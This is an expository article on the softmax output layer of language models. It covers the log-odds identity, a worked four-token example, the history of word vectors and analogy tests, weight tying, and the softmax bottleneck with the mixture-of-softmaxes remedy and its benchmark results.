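# The softmax bottleneck and the log-linear output layer of language models

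## How a language model turns a hidden state into next-token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. The software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

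A language model uses nearly all of its computation to process the text so far, called the context. The last step, called the output layer or LM head (for "language modelling head"), is much simpler. Godey and Artzi (2026) observe in *Lost in Backpropagation* that models with very different inner designs all end with one multiplication by a matrix, followed by a function called the softmax. They describe a language model as a very large feature extractor followed by an ordinary classifier whose classes are the tokens.

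### The vocabulary, the hidden state and the unembedding matrix

Developers choose the vocabulary, a list of V tokens, before training the model. For each context, the model computes a hidden state h, a list of d numbers, where d is the hidden size. The output layer has an unembedding vector w_y, also of length d, for each token y. These vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix W, which has V rows and d columns. Training sets the entries of W, which then stay the same for every context, so only h changes from one context to the next.

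The output layer scores a token by multiplying h and w_y entry by entry and adding up the products. This inner product is the token's logit.

A model also needs a vector for each input token. "Tied" models use one matrix for both the input and unembedding vectors. Others learn two matrices, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in these models a token's input vector and its unembedding vector are largely orthogonal. The discussion below uses only the unembedding vectors.

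In current models V is much larger than d. The first three rows below come from *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026), which lists both numbers for 23 families of open models. The fourth row combines the hidden size of the smaller of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) with the vocabulary size in NVIDIA's software module for the same models, *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config*.

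| Model | Year | V | d | V divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2026 | 248,320 | 2,560 | 97 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | 201,088 | 2,880 | 70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 202,048 | 5,120 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 129,280 | 4,096 | 32 |

The counts are numbers of rows in W, and a few rows may be padding that no token uses. Vocabularies have grown quickly since Llama 2, which had 32,000 tokens in 2023. A larger vocabulary makes W larger, and the model multiplies by all V times d entries of W for every token it generates. In Qwen3.5-4B, W has 636 million weights, about 16% of the four billion in the model's name.

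Since W is fixed, the next-token probabilities depend on the context only through h. DeepSeek used this when it trained one model to imitate the full output distributions of more than ten specialist models. Storing a logit for each of more than 100,000 tokens, at every position and for every specialist, would have taken too much disk space, so DeepSeek saved the hidden states and recomputed the logits when needed. In a model as wide as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the hidden state at each position has 7,168 numbers.

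### The softmax and the log-odds of two tokens

Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

P(y) = exp(h·w_y) / Z(h), where Z(h) = Σ_v exp(h·w_v)

Dividing by Z(h), the sum over all V tokens, makes the probabilities add up to 1. An exponential is always positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero, and even the padding rows get some. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, measured the average probability of these rows in a set of open models and found it was below three in ten million.

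The formula is not peculiar to the last step of language models. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, point to the attention mechanism inside transformers and to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, as other places where it turns up. They move the sum into the exponent, which amounts to taking logarithms (natural ones, here and below):

log P(y) = h·w_y − log Z(h)

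The first term is linear in h. The second is nonlinear in h but has the same value for every token, so the log-probabilities are linear in the hidden state up to this shared term. Models of this form are called log-linear.

Now take two tokens, a and b, in one context. Both log-probabilities contain the same log Z(h), and subtracting one from the other removes it:

log P(a) − log P(b) = [h·w_a − log Z(h)] − [h·w_b − log Z(h)] = h·w_a − h·w_b

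The left-hand side is the logarithm of the ratio P(a)/P(b), which is the log-odds of a over b. The right-hand side is a single inner product, so

log [P(a)/P(b)] = h·(w_a − w_b)

Much of the work on the output layer relies on this identity. The log-odds of two tokens depend on the context only through h, and on the unembedding weights only through the fixed vector w_a − w_b. A log-odds of 0 means the two tokens are equally likely, 1 means the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second, and −1 means the second is about 2.7 times as likely as the first.

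With one token as the reference, the log-odds of all the other tokens against it are a linear function of the hidden state h. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) contains a theorem to this effect.

The identity holds for two tokens predicted from the same hidden state, because their normalising sums cancel. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering the behaviour of language models, applies it to two "completions" of one prompt, which is correct when each completion is a single token. In a longer completion, each token is predicted from its own hidden state. Once the first tokens differ, the two completions no longer share a context, so their normalising sums differ and do not cancel.

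### Changes that leave every probability alone

Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator of the softmax and every term of the sum in its denominator by exp(c), which cancels.

Adding the same vector u to every unembedding vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each logit changes from h·w_y to h·w_y + h·u, and although h·u varies between contexts, it is the same for all tokens within a context. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024) note this invariance in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*.

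Only the differences between logits, and between unembedding vectors, affect the probabilities. In Xu's example, "cup" and "glass" may both be likely after "She poured the milk into the". Raising both logits equally lowers the probability of every other token but doesn't change the relative probability of the two words. A much smaller change in the difference between the logits can reverse which word is more likely.

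Kadav and colleagues used this freedom when storing W at low precision. Before rounding the weights, they subtracted various multiples of the average row from every row. At full precision, the shifted matrices reproduced the original output distributions to within rounding error. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, rounding the original matrix to four bits per weight produced a KL divergence of 1.23 nats from the unrounded model. (KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal; a nat is its unit under natural logarithms.) Subtracting four times the average row before rounding reduced the divergence to 0.35 nats. Rounding errors differ from token to token, so they do not cancel in the softmax as a common shift does.

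Some models add a fixed bias b_y to each logit, so the log-odds become h·(w_a − w_b) plus a constant b_a − b_b. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), a bias in GPT-2's final normalisation has the same effect. The final normalisation also rescales the last layer's output according to that output's size, so the log-odds identity holds only for the state after normalisation, which is the h in the formulas above.

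Neither part affects the argument, but a cap on the logits does. Google's Gemma 4 passes every logit through a tanh curve that flattens out at 30 and −30 before applying the softmax. Logits of 0 and 2 are still 2.0 apart after the cap, but logits of 20 and 22 are only about 1.3 apart. Adding the same constant to every logit can therefore change the probabilities, and the log-odds are no longer exactly linear in h. Kadav and colleagues had to add the subtracted amount back before the cap to keep Gemma 4's probabilities unchanged. The cap doesn't change the order of the tokens, because the curve always rises.

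### A model with four tokens

A toy model small enough to check by hand illustrates this. Its vocabulary is king, queen, man and woman, and d = 2. The unembedding vectors in the table are made up, and the hidden state is h = (1, 0.5).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.53 |
| queen | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.20 |
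| man | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.20 |
| woman | (0, −1) | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

The logit of king, for instance, is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and its exponential is 4.48. The exponentials of all the logits add up to 8.39, so the probability of king is 4.48 / 8.39 = 0.53.

The log-odds of king over queen are 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and those of man over woman are 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0. They are equal for any h because the vector from queen to king, (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), is the same as the vector from woman to man, (0, 1) − (0, −1) = (0, 2). Both log-odds are therefore twice the second entry of h in every context. With h = (1, −1), both are −2, and the most likely tokens are queen, at 0.64, and woman, at 0.24.

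Subtracting the average of the four vectors, (0.5, 0), from each of them lowers every logit for h = (1, 0.5) by 0.5. The logits become 1.0, 0, 0 and −1.0, and the probabilities are still those in the table.

Lengthening h without changing its direction changes the probabilities. At h = (0, 0), all four tokens have probability 0.25. The probability of king rises to 0.53 at (1, 0.5) and to 0.78 at (2, 1), which is twice as long. The log-odds of king over queen rise in equal steps, from 0 to 1 to 2, but the log-probability of king rises from −1.39 to −0.63 and then only to −0.25, because Z(h) grows too. The output layer makes the log-odds between two tokens linear in h, but not the log-probability of a single token.

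This model also cannot produce some distributions. The logits of king and woman always add up to the first entry of h, and so do the logits of queen and man, so P(king) × P(woman) equals P(queen) × P(man) in every context. If the correct probabilities in some context were 0.4 each for king and woman and 0.1 each for queen and man, the first product would be 0.16 and the second 0.01, so no hidden state gives this distribution. With other unembedding vectors the model could produce it, but it would then be unable to produce some others, because four tokens have three independent log-odds and h has only two numbers to set them.

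Qwen3.5-4B sets 248,319 log-odds using the 2,560 numbers in its hidden state, so it can't produce every combination of log-odds. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. Researchers usually state it as a bound on the rank of a table of log-probabilities, and they have long disputed how much it harms real models.

The other consequence is that the log-odds between two tokens are linear in the hidden state. In the toy model, the single direction (0, 2) determines the log-odds of both king against queen and man against woman, because the vectors were chosen that way. If training arranges the unembedding vectors of a large model in a roughly similar pattern, single directions in the space of hidden states could represent concepts such as gender or language. The algebra allows this but does not guarantee it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026)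 stress that the softmax formula applies to the state immediately before the unembedding matrix, so results derived from it do not carry over to earlier layers.

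## 2003 to 2016: Word vectors and ratios of probabilities

The inner-product output layer grew out of attempts to replace n-gram models, which estimate the probability of the next word by counting how often it followed the previous few words in the training text. Most longer sequences never occur in the training text, and the counts don't take similarities between words into account.

In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) gave each word in a vocabulary of about 17,000 a learned vector of 30 to 100 numbers. They wanted training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" to make "A dog was running in a room" more likely too. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, and so do "walking" and "running", a network whose output varies smoothly with its input gives both sentences similar probabilities. Training on one sentence therefore raises the probability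 of many others.

Their network joined the vectors of the previous words end to end into one long vector x. In the notation used above, it then computed

h = tanh(Hx + a), logit of y = h·w_y + b_y

where H, a and the biases b_y are learned weights, and a softmax followed. This is the output layer of current models with a bias for each word. In most runs Bengio and colleagues also let x contribute to the logits directly, which amounts to appending x to h.

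They measured the result by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the true next word; lower is better. On the Brown corpus, about a million words of English, averaging the network's predictions with those of a three-word n-gram model gave a perplexity of 252, against 312 for the best n-gram model. On 14 million words of news, the combined model reached 109 against 117, after three weeks of training on 40 processors. Scoring every word in the vocabulary took 99.7% of the arithmetic.

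The word "bottleneck" already appears in this paper, where it describes a possible benefit. Without the direct link from x, training took twice as many passes over the text and ended at a slightly lower perplexity. Bengio and colleagues suggested that the hidden units then "form a tight bottleneck which might force better generalization". The evidence was thin because the runs without the link also had more hidden units.

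Mnih and Hinton (2007), in *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling*, removed the tanh from this design. Their best model multiplies the vector of each context word by a matrix for its position and adds up the results to get h. The logit of a word is again h·w_y plus a bias. The dot product is linear in h and w_y separately, so they called the model log-bilinear. With ten words of context, it reached a perplexity of 107.8 on the same news text, against 123.2 for the best n-gram model. The 2003 network had reached 109 only when combined with an n-gram model.

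Mnih and Hinton also designed their models around short word vectors. Another of their three models, with 18,000 words, 1,000 hidden units and two words of context, would have needed 54 million weights without them. Routing every interaction through word vectors of 100 numbers reduced this to 2.1 million, but forced each large matrix to be a product of two low-rank matrices. They also expected vectors for the predicted words to help with very large vocabularies, though they had not yet tested this.

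### The analogy test

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that the differences between such vectors are regular, so pairs of words related in the same way tend to have similar differences. They took word vectors from a recurrent neural language model, which reads text one word at a time, and wrote 8,000 questions such as "good is to best as smart is to what?". To answer this one, they computed best − good + smart and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. (The cosine is the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length one.) In a famous example, king − man + woman is close to queen.

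Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, repeated the test with word2vec, a program that Mikolov and colleagues had released for training word vectors quickly. Using vectors of 600 numbers, they got 54% of the 8,000 questions right, and 63% of a second set of 19,544 that also covers facts such as capitals and currencies. Guessing would have scored close to zero, because the answer could be almost any of 189,533 words.

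Levy and Goldberg then showed that, for vectors of length one, the arithmetic is the same as looking for the word x that maximises

cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

The task becomes finding a word that is similar to king and to woman but not to man. One large similarity can outweigh the other two. For the country that is to Baghdad as England is to London, the method returned Mosul, which is very similar to Baghdad. Multiplying and dividing the similarities instead of adding and subtracting them corrected this case and raised the scores to 59% and 67%.

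Plain count vectors, which have one entry for every possible neighbouring word and use no neural network, scored 57% and 68% with the same change. The regularity must therefore already be present in the statistics of which words occur together. The scores of the word2vec vectors fell to 9% and 15% when the method compared only directions, requiring the step from king to the answer to be parallel to the step from man to woman.

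### What the inner products of word2vec equal

Word2vec learns two vectors for every word, a word vector w and a context vector c for when the word appears as a neighbour. Its most popular training method raises w·c for each pair of neighbouring words in the text, and lowers w·c for k randomly drawn neighbours per pair.

In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg worked out where this process settles. Write #(w,c) for the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) for the counts of each word, and D for the total number of pairs. The part of the objective that depends on x = w·c is

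#(w,c) log σ(x) + k #(w) #(c)/D · log σ(−x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Setting its derivative to zero gives #(w,c) σ(−x) = k #(w) #(c)/D · σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = exp(x), the solution is

w·c = log [#(w,c) D / (#(w) #(c))] − log k = PMI(w,c) − log k

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists had used for decades, is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Word2vec in effect factorises a table of PMI values, shifted by log k, into a matrix of word vectors w and a matrix of context vectors c. Noise-contrastive estimation, a related training method, leads to w·c = log P(w|c) − log k. Apart from the shift, these values form the log-probability matrix of a language model whose context is a single word.

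The result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for each inner product to vary independently. Pairs that never occur have a PMI of minus infinity, which no finite vectors can reproduce. With fewer dimensions, training cannot fit every pair exactly, and the errors tend to be larger on rare pairs than on frequent ones. With k = 1, word2vec ended 31% away from the best possible value of its objective with 100 dimensions and 7% away with 1,000. But Levy and Goldberg found that getting closer to the optimum did not always improve the vectors' performance on linguistic tests.

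### From ratios of probabilities to differences of vectors

The factorisation explains what an inner product means but not why differences of vectors should encode relations. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from the relations. They compared how often various words k occur near "ice" and near "steam":

| | k = solid | k = gas | k = water | k = fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
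| P(k given ice) | 0.00019 | 0.000066 | 0.0030 | 0.000017 |
| P(k given steam) | 0.000022 | 0.00078 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
| Ratio | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

Water is a frequent neighbour of both words and fashion a rare neighbour of both, and in both cases the ratio is close to 1. Only solid and gas, which separate ice from steam, have ratios far from 1. Pennington and colleagues therefore wanted vectors that reproduce the ratios. Vectors have a natural difference, so they required

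F((w_ice − w_steam)·c_k) = P(k given ice) / P(k given steam)

for some function F. The function has to turn a difference into a ratio, and the exponential does this. Taking logarithms, w_ice·c_k must equal log P(k given ice), which is the logarithm of the number of times the two words occur together minus the logarithm of the total for ice. The total does not depend on k, so a bias can absorb it. A second bias restores the symmetry between the two words:

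w_i·c_k + b_i + b_k = log X_ik

Here X_ik is the number of times words i and k occur together. GloVe fits this equation by least squares, giving frequent pairs more weight up to a cap.

The equation has the same form as the log-odds identity of the output layer. Among the words found near k, the log-odds of ice over steam are c_k·(w_ice − w_steam) + b_ice − b_steam, with c_k in place of the hidden state.

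### A model in which the logarithms come out by themselves

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, objected that this derivation assumes the linear structure it is meant to explain. They also found that fitting PMI values directly with inner products left an average error of 17%, often more than the gap between the right answer to an analogy and the runner-up.

They proposed a model of how text comes about. A hidden vector h, standing for the topic, drifts slowly as the text goes on, and at each step the model emits word y with probability exp(h·w_y)/Z(h). This is the softmax of the output layer with a random walk in place of a neural network. If the word vectors spread evenly over all directions, Z(h) is almost the same number Z for every h. Averaging over h then gives, for two neighbouring words a and b,

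log P(a) ≈ |w_a|²/2d − log Z

log P(a,b) ≈ |w_a + w_b|²/2d − 2 log Z

Subtracting the log-probabilities of words a and b from the log-probability of the pair gives PMI(a,b) ≈ w_a·w_b/d. For vectors trained on Wikipedia, Z(h) stayed mostly within 10% of its average over 1,000 random directions. The squared length of a word's vector had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the word's frequency, as the first formula predicts.

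The model also suggests why analogies survive the errors. Suppose that all pairs in a relation share the same ratios, up to noise, as in the GloVe argument. Each vocabulary word k then gives one noisy equation for the difference w_a − w_b, which has only d unknowns. Solving many equations for few unknowns reduces the noise by averaging, and Arora and colleagues proved that its relative size shrinks by a factor of about √(d/n) for n words. With 300 dimensions and their 68,430 words, that is roughly one fifteenth. Low-dimensional vectors therefore help here for a different reason than the usual one, that smaller models generalise better. The argument still assumes the shared ratios rather than explaining them.

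### What the test measures

The standard analogy test excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this rule. Across the whole test, the nearest vector then belonged to the third word of the question (king in "man is to woman as king is to what?") in 93% of cases and to the second in 5%. The offset between the first two words is usually too small to move the result away from the third word's vector.

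Linzen then ignored the offset and returned the nearest neighbour of the third word, which solved 70% of the plurals, since "bananas" is close to "banana". Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45% of them. Reversing the questions should make no difference if the offset is consistent, but accuracy fell from 90% to 53% on common capitals.

The offset does help, since the usual method scored 60% over all categories and the nearest neighbour alone scored about 24%. A good score on plurals, however, is mostly evidence that related words lie close together, and only weak evidence of a shared direction.

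### When analogies hold exactly

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, looked for exact conditions for linear analogies without assuming evenly spread vectors, because measurements on word2vec had contradicted that assumption. They assumed instead that the inner products match the shifted PMI table perfectly. For every word k, the logarithm of P(k given king)/P(k given queen) is then c_k·(w_king − w_queen). If this ratio equals the ratio for man and woman for every k, the two vector differences have the same inner product with every context vector, so they must be identical when the context vectors span the space. The converse also holds, which proves the conjecture behind GloVe for word2vec. The four-token model above contains an exact analogy of this kind.

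Their main theorem replaces the ratios over the whole vocabulary with a quantity for each pair of words, csPMI(x,y) = PMI(x,y) + log P(x,y). Under further assumptions, mainly that the context vectors are a scaled copy of the word vectors, the squared distance between two word vectors is a constant minus a multiple of their csPMI. The four word vectors in an exact analogy form a parallelogram, so king and queen must have the same csPMI as man and woman, king and man must have the same csPMI as queen and woman, and the four vectors must lie in one plane.

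On Wikipedia the correlation between csPMI and squared distance had a magnitude of only 0.50, so the theorem describes real vectors loosely. It was better at predicting which analogies fail. Accuracy was lower for relations in which csPMI varied more, with a correlation of −0.70. Accuracy was 95% for common capitals, whose word pairs occurred together a median of 3,436 times, and 9% for currencies, whose pairs had a median of 19.

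Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that the analogy persists even after pairs such as king–queen and man–woman are removed from the corpus. This fits the ratio condition better than csPMI, because the csPMI of king and queen depends on how often those two words occur together, whereas the ratios depend on how often each occurs with every other word.

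### One matrix for input and output

Word2vec and GloVe users generally discarded the context vectors after training, but a language model uses both the word vectors and the context vectors. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2003 that a model with separate output weights doesn't use the similarities between output words, and they sketched a variant that shares vectors between input and output. Mnih and Hinton's log-bilinear model used the same matrix for both.

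In 2016 two groups brought the idea, now called weight tying, to recurrent networks. Press and Wolf reported in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* that the output vectors of such networks outperformed the input vectors on standard tests of word-vector quality. Using one matrix for both sets of vectors lowered perplexity, and it shrank translation models to less than half their size without making them perform worse. Inan, Khosravi and Socher reached the same design in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers* from a theoretical argument about the training loss. They argued that standard training wastes information and parameters by treating each word as an isolated class. Their models achieved the best results of the time on the Penn Treebank, a standard benchmark.

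GPT-2, BERT and Google's Gemma models adopted tying. It saves a smaller share of parameters in larger models. In Pythia, a family of open research models, the input and output matrices make up 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter version and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version (*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, 2026). Many larger models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2, keep separate matrices (*Kronecker Embeddings*, 2026).

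A tied matrix resembles the unembedding matrices of comparable untied models more than their input matrices, probably because the signal from the output layer dominates early in training.

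## 2017: The rank limit and the mixture of softmaxes

By 2017 the best word-level language models were recurrent networks with an inner-product output layer. With enough units, such a network can approximate any function of the context, so in principle it can supply any hidden state the output layer needs. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) asked whether a suitable hidden state always exists. Levy and Goldberg had treated word2vec as a factorisation of a table of PMI values, and Yang and colleagues treated a whole language model as a factorisation too.

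### The proof

Suppose a language has N contexts, and every token has some positive probability in each. Let A be the table of the logarithms of these true probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token. A perfect model's log-probability matrix would be A.

The model's hidden states can be stacked into a matrix H with N rows and d columns. The table of all the model's logits is then the product H Wᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped. Each row of the table is a sum of the d columns of W, weighted by the entries of that row's hidden state h. All the rows lie in a space of at most d dimensions, so the table's rank is at most d, however many contexts there are.

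To get from logits to log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts log Z(h) from every entry in a row:

log P(· | c) = W h_c − log Z(h_c) · (1, 1, …, 1)

Each row is now a weighted sum of the d columns of W and one further vector, the vector of ones. Hence

rank(log P) ≤ d + 1

Although log Z(h) is a complicated function of h, it always multiplies the same vector, so it adds at most one dimension. The bound holds for any network below the output layer, regardless of its depth or how long it is trained. Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sigsoftmax* that a bias for each token can add one more dimension, which raises the limit to d + 2.

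The softmax bottleneck is a corollary. If d < rank(A) − 1, then for every setting of the weights, the model gets the next-token distribution wrong for at least one context. This also holds for a language with infinitely many contexts, because the argument needs only a finite set of contexts with too high a rank.

Yang and colleagues also proved a converse. Two tables of logits that give the same probabilities also give the same log-odds for every pair of tokens, so they can differ only by a constant added to each row, which can vary by row. The tables that produce the true distribution are therefore A and every table that differs from it in this way. Their ranks differ by at most 1. A network that can output any hidden state can match the language exactly if and only if d is at least the smallest of these ranks.

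The four-token model with king, queen, man and woman has d = 2, so its log-probabilities can span at most three of four dimensions. The earlier constraint on its probabilities is linear in their logarithms and removes the fourth dimension.

### What the proof leaves open

The corollary establishes that the model gets the distribution wrong in some context, but not how large the error is or which tokens it affects. Another toy language shows how mild the error can be. It has four tokens and four contexts, and each context gives probability 0.7 to a different token and 0.1 to each of the others. The four rows of log-probabilities are linearly independent, so the rank is 4, and a model with d = 2 must get at least one context's distribution wrong.

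Suppose the four unembedding vectors are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and in each context h points towards the favoured token with a length of 1.63. The favoured token then gets its true probability of 0.7, but the other three get 0.137, 0.137 and 0.027 instead of 0.1 each. The KL divergence from the true distribution is 0.07 nats. With d = 3 the error disappears, because the four vectors can be at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which gives the other three tokens equal probabilities.

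Godey and Artzi proved that, for any vocabulary size, two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in every context its correct probability to any precision. One way to show this is to place all V token vectors around a circle. As h grows longer in the direction of one token's vector, that token's probability rises smoothly from 1/V towards 1. The most likely token always has a true probability of at least 1/V, so some length of h gives the right value. The errors are then in the probabilities of the less likely tokens. *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends the result to several top tokens at once.

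Rank is also a poor measure of how large a model's error must be. Tiny random changes to the entries of a low-rank table almost always give it full rank but hardly change the probabilities. So if the true table's rank is far above d, a model cannot match it exactly but may still come very close.

### The hypothesis that language has high rank

The limit affects real models only if the rank of A for a natural language is larger than d + 1. In 2017 d was typically a few hundred, and V, the highest possible rank, could reach 100,000. Nobody knows the true next-token distribution of a language, so nobody can compute the rank of A. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that the rank is high and gave three reasons.

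One was that predictions depend on subtle features of the context. After "north", the words "korea" and "korean" are likely in an article on international politics and unlikely in a textbook on American history. In 2017 they wrote that such dependence "should result in a high-rank matrix", and in the final version they called this step a hypothesis too. Context dependence does not by itself require high rank. A hidden state of a few hundred numbers can produce infinitely many distributions, and a single direction that separates foreign news from domestic history would be enough to raise the probability of "korea" in the right contexts.

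If the matrix of log-probabilities had low rank, every row would be a weighted combination, with positive or negative weights, of a few hundred basic rows. Yang and colleagues knew of no concept in linguistics or cognitive science that could correspond to these basic rows, and they doubted that a few hundred basic meanings could cover everyday speech, let alone specialised fields. But the basic rows need not match meanings that anyone has named, so this argument is suggestive at best.

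Their remaining reason was that, in experiments, a model without the rank limit predicted text better than models with it. This supports their view only if rank explains the improvement, which later experiments called into question. Direct tests on real text came much later still. One of them, *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026), found that a low-rank table fitted the next-token counts well.

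### Averaging probabilities

Yang and colleagues rejected two simple ways around the rank limit. The first, an n-gram model, needs an entry for every token in every context and generalises badly. The second, making d as large as V, needs V² output weights. For the 10,000-word vocabulary of the Penn Treebank, that is 100 million weights, about four times the total number of parameters in the strongest existing model for that benchmark. Widening the hidden state beyond several hundred dimensions had also not improved results on such small corpora at the time.

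They proposed the mixture of softmaxes (MoS) instead. The network computes K hidden states h_1, …, h_K from one context, turns each into a full probability distribution, and averages the distributions:

P(y) = Σ_k π_k · exp(h_k·w_y) / Z(h_k), where π_1 + … + π_K = 1

All K softmaxes share one unembedding matrix. The model computes h_k = tanh(U_k g), where g is the output of the last recurrent layer and U_k is a learned matrix. The weights π_k come from a softmax over K scores, each the inner product of g with a learned vector. The extra parameters are therefore few compared with those in W, and reducing d can offset them. The formula also describes a two-step process in which the model draws a number k, which might stand for a topic, and then draws a word from the k-th distribution.

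To see why the rank limit no longer applies, take the logarithm:

log P(y) = log Σ_k exp(h_k·w_y + log π_k − log Z(h_k))

With K = 1, the logarithm undoes the exponential and the result is linear in h. Kanai and colleagues identified this cancellation as the cause of the bottleneck. With two or more terms, the logarithm of the sum is a nonlinear function of the logits, so the rows of the log-probability matrix no longer have to stay in a space of d + 1 dimensions. The log-odds of two tokens are also no longer linear in the hidden state.

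A design that looks almost the same keeps the limit. The mixture of contexts (MoC) averages the hidden states, and then applies one softmax:

P(y) = exp(h'·w_y) / Z(h'), where h' = Σ_k π_k h_k

The average h' is just another vector of d numbers, so this is an ordinary softmax. The four-token model shows the difference. No hidden state could give it probabilities of 0.4 for king and woman and 0.1 for queen and man, but two equally weighted hidden states can:

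| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of h_1 = (2.06, 1.03) | 0.787 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.013 |
| Softmax of h_2 = (−2.06, −1.03) | 0.013 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.787 |
| Average of the probabilities (MoS) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Softmax of the average hidden state (MoC) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two hidden states cancel when the model averages them first, and all the information is lost.

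Merity (2017), in the blog post *Understanding the Mixture of Softmaxes (MoS)*, checked the effect on rank using random, untrained weights. Merity stacked the outputs of a layer with d = 32 and 1,000 words for 2,048 random hidden states. The rank was 34 for an ordinary softmax and 34 for MoC, whatever the number of hidden states. It was 629 for a mixture of two softmaxes, 979 for three and 997 for five. The rank of 34 matches the limit of d + 2 for a layer with biases, though Merity had expected 32 or perhaps 33 for the ordinary softmax and suspected numerical error.

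Random weights are enough to give a mixture of softmaxes a high rank, so a high rank after training doesn't show that the model benefits from it. Evidence of a benefit has to come from the model's predictions.

### Results on text

Yang and colleagues added MoS, with 15 softmaxes, to AWD-LSTM, a heavily regularised recurrent model that Merity and others had released shortly before. On the Penn Treebank they reduced d from 400 to 280, which left the model with 22 million parameters, compared with 24 million for the original. On WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of about 33,000 words, their model had 35 million, compared with 33 million for the original.

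Yang, Dai and colleagues (2018) added a much larger test to the final version of *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. The test used the One Billion Word corpus with the 100,000 most frequent words, a plain two-layer recurrent network, and seven softmaxes with d = 900. The baseline had a single softmax with d = 1,024 and slightly more parameters (119 million against 113 million).

| Test perplexity | Softmax | MoS |
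|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 57.3 | 54.44 |
| Penn Treebank, dynamic evaluation | 51.1 | 47.69 |
| WikiText-2 | 65.8 | 61.45 |
| WikiText-2, dynamic evaluation | 44.3 | 40.68 |
| One Billion Word | 42.77 | 37.10 |

Under dynamic evaluation, a model keeps adjusting its weights to the test text it has already read. The results on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 were the best at the time. The true next word got about 5% more probability on average on the Penn Treebank (without dynamic evaluation), 7% more on WikiText-2 and 15% more on One Billion Word.

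The One Billion Word result is the strongest evidence. Performance on the two small corpora depends heavily on regularisation, meaning methods that keep a model from memorising its training text. On One Billion Word, neither model used dropout, the main such method, and overfitting was unlikely. MoS also had a lower perplexity on the training text, 36.39 against 41.47, so its advantage came at least partly from fitting the data better. Yang and colleagues did not tune the settings of MoS for this corpus.

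They also tried the method on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, where the model had to produce replies. Perplexity was 34.7 with a softmax, 33.3 with MoC and 32.7 with MoS, and the MoS model's replies overlapped slightly more with the real ones.

### Was it the rank?

A mixture of softmaxes differs from a single softmax in more than rank. It adds a layer, and it needs its own training settings. Yang and colleagues ran two comparisons to isolate the effect of averaging probabilities, leaving out the final round of fine-tuning to save computation:

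| Test perplexity without fine-tuning | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| MoS | 55.97 | 63.33 |
| MoC, same size and layers as MoS | 57.55 | 65.98 |
| Softmax, its own settings | 58.95 | 65.40 |
| Softmax, settings of MoS | 74.86 | 69.18 |

MoC has exactly as many parameters as MoS. It did better than the ordinary softmax on the Penn Treebank but worse on WikiText-2, so the extra layer explains only about half of MoS's gain on the Penn Treebank and none of it on WikiText-2. This is good evidence that averaging probabilities helps.

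The last row is weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues took it to rule out training settings as the main source of the improvement, but settings chosen by hand for one design often suit another badly. The softmax's poor scores under the MoS settings do not show how well it could do with settings tuned as carefully for it.

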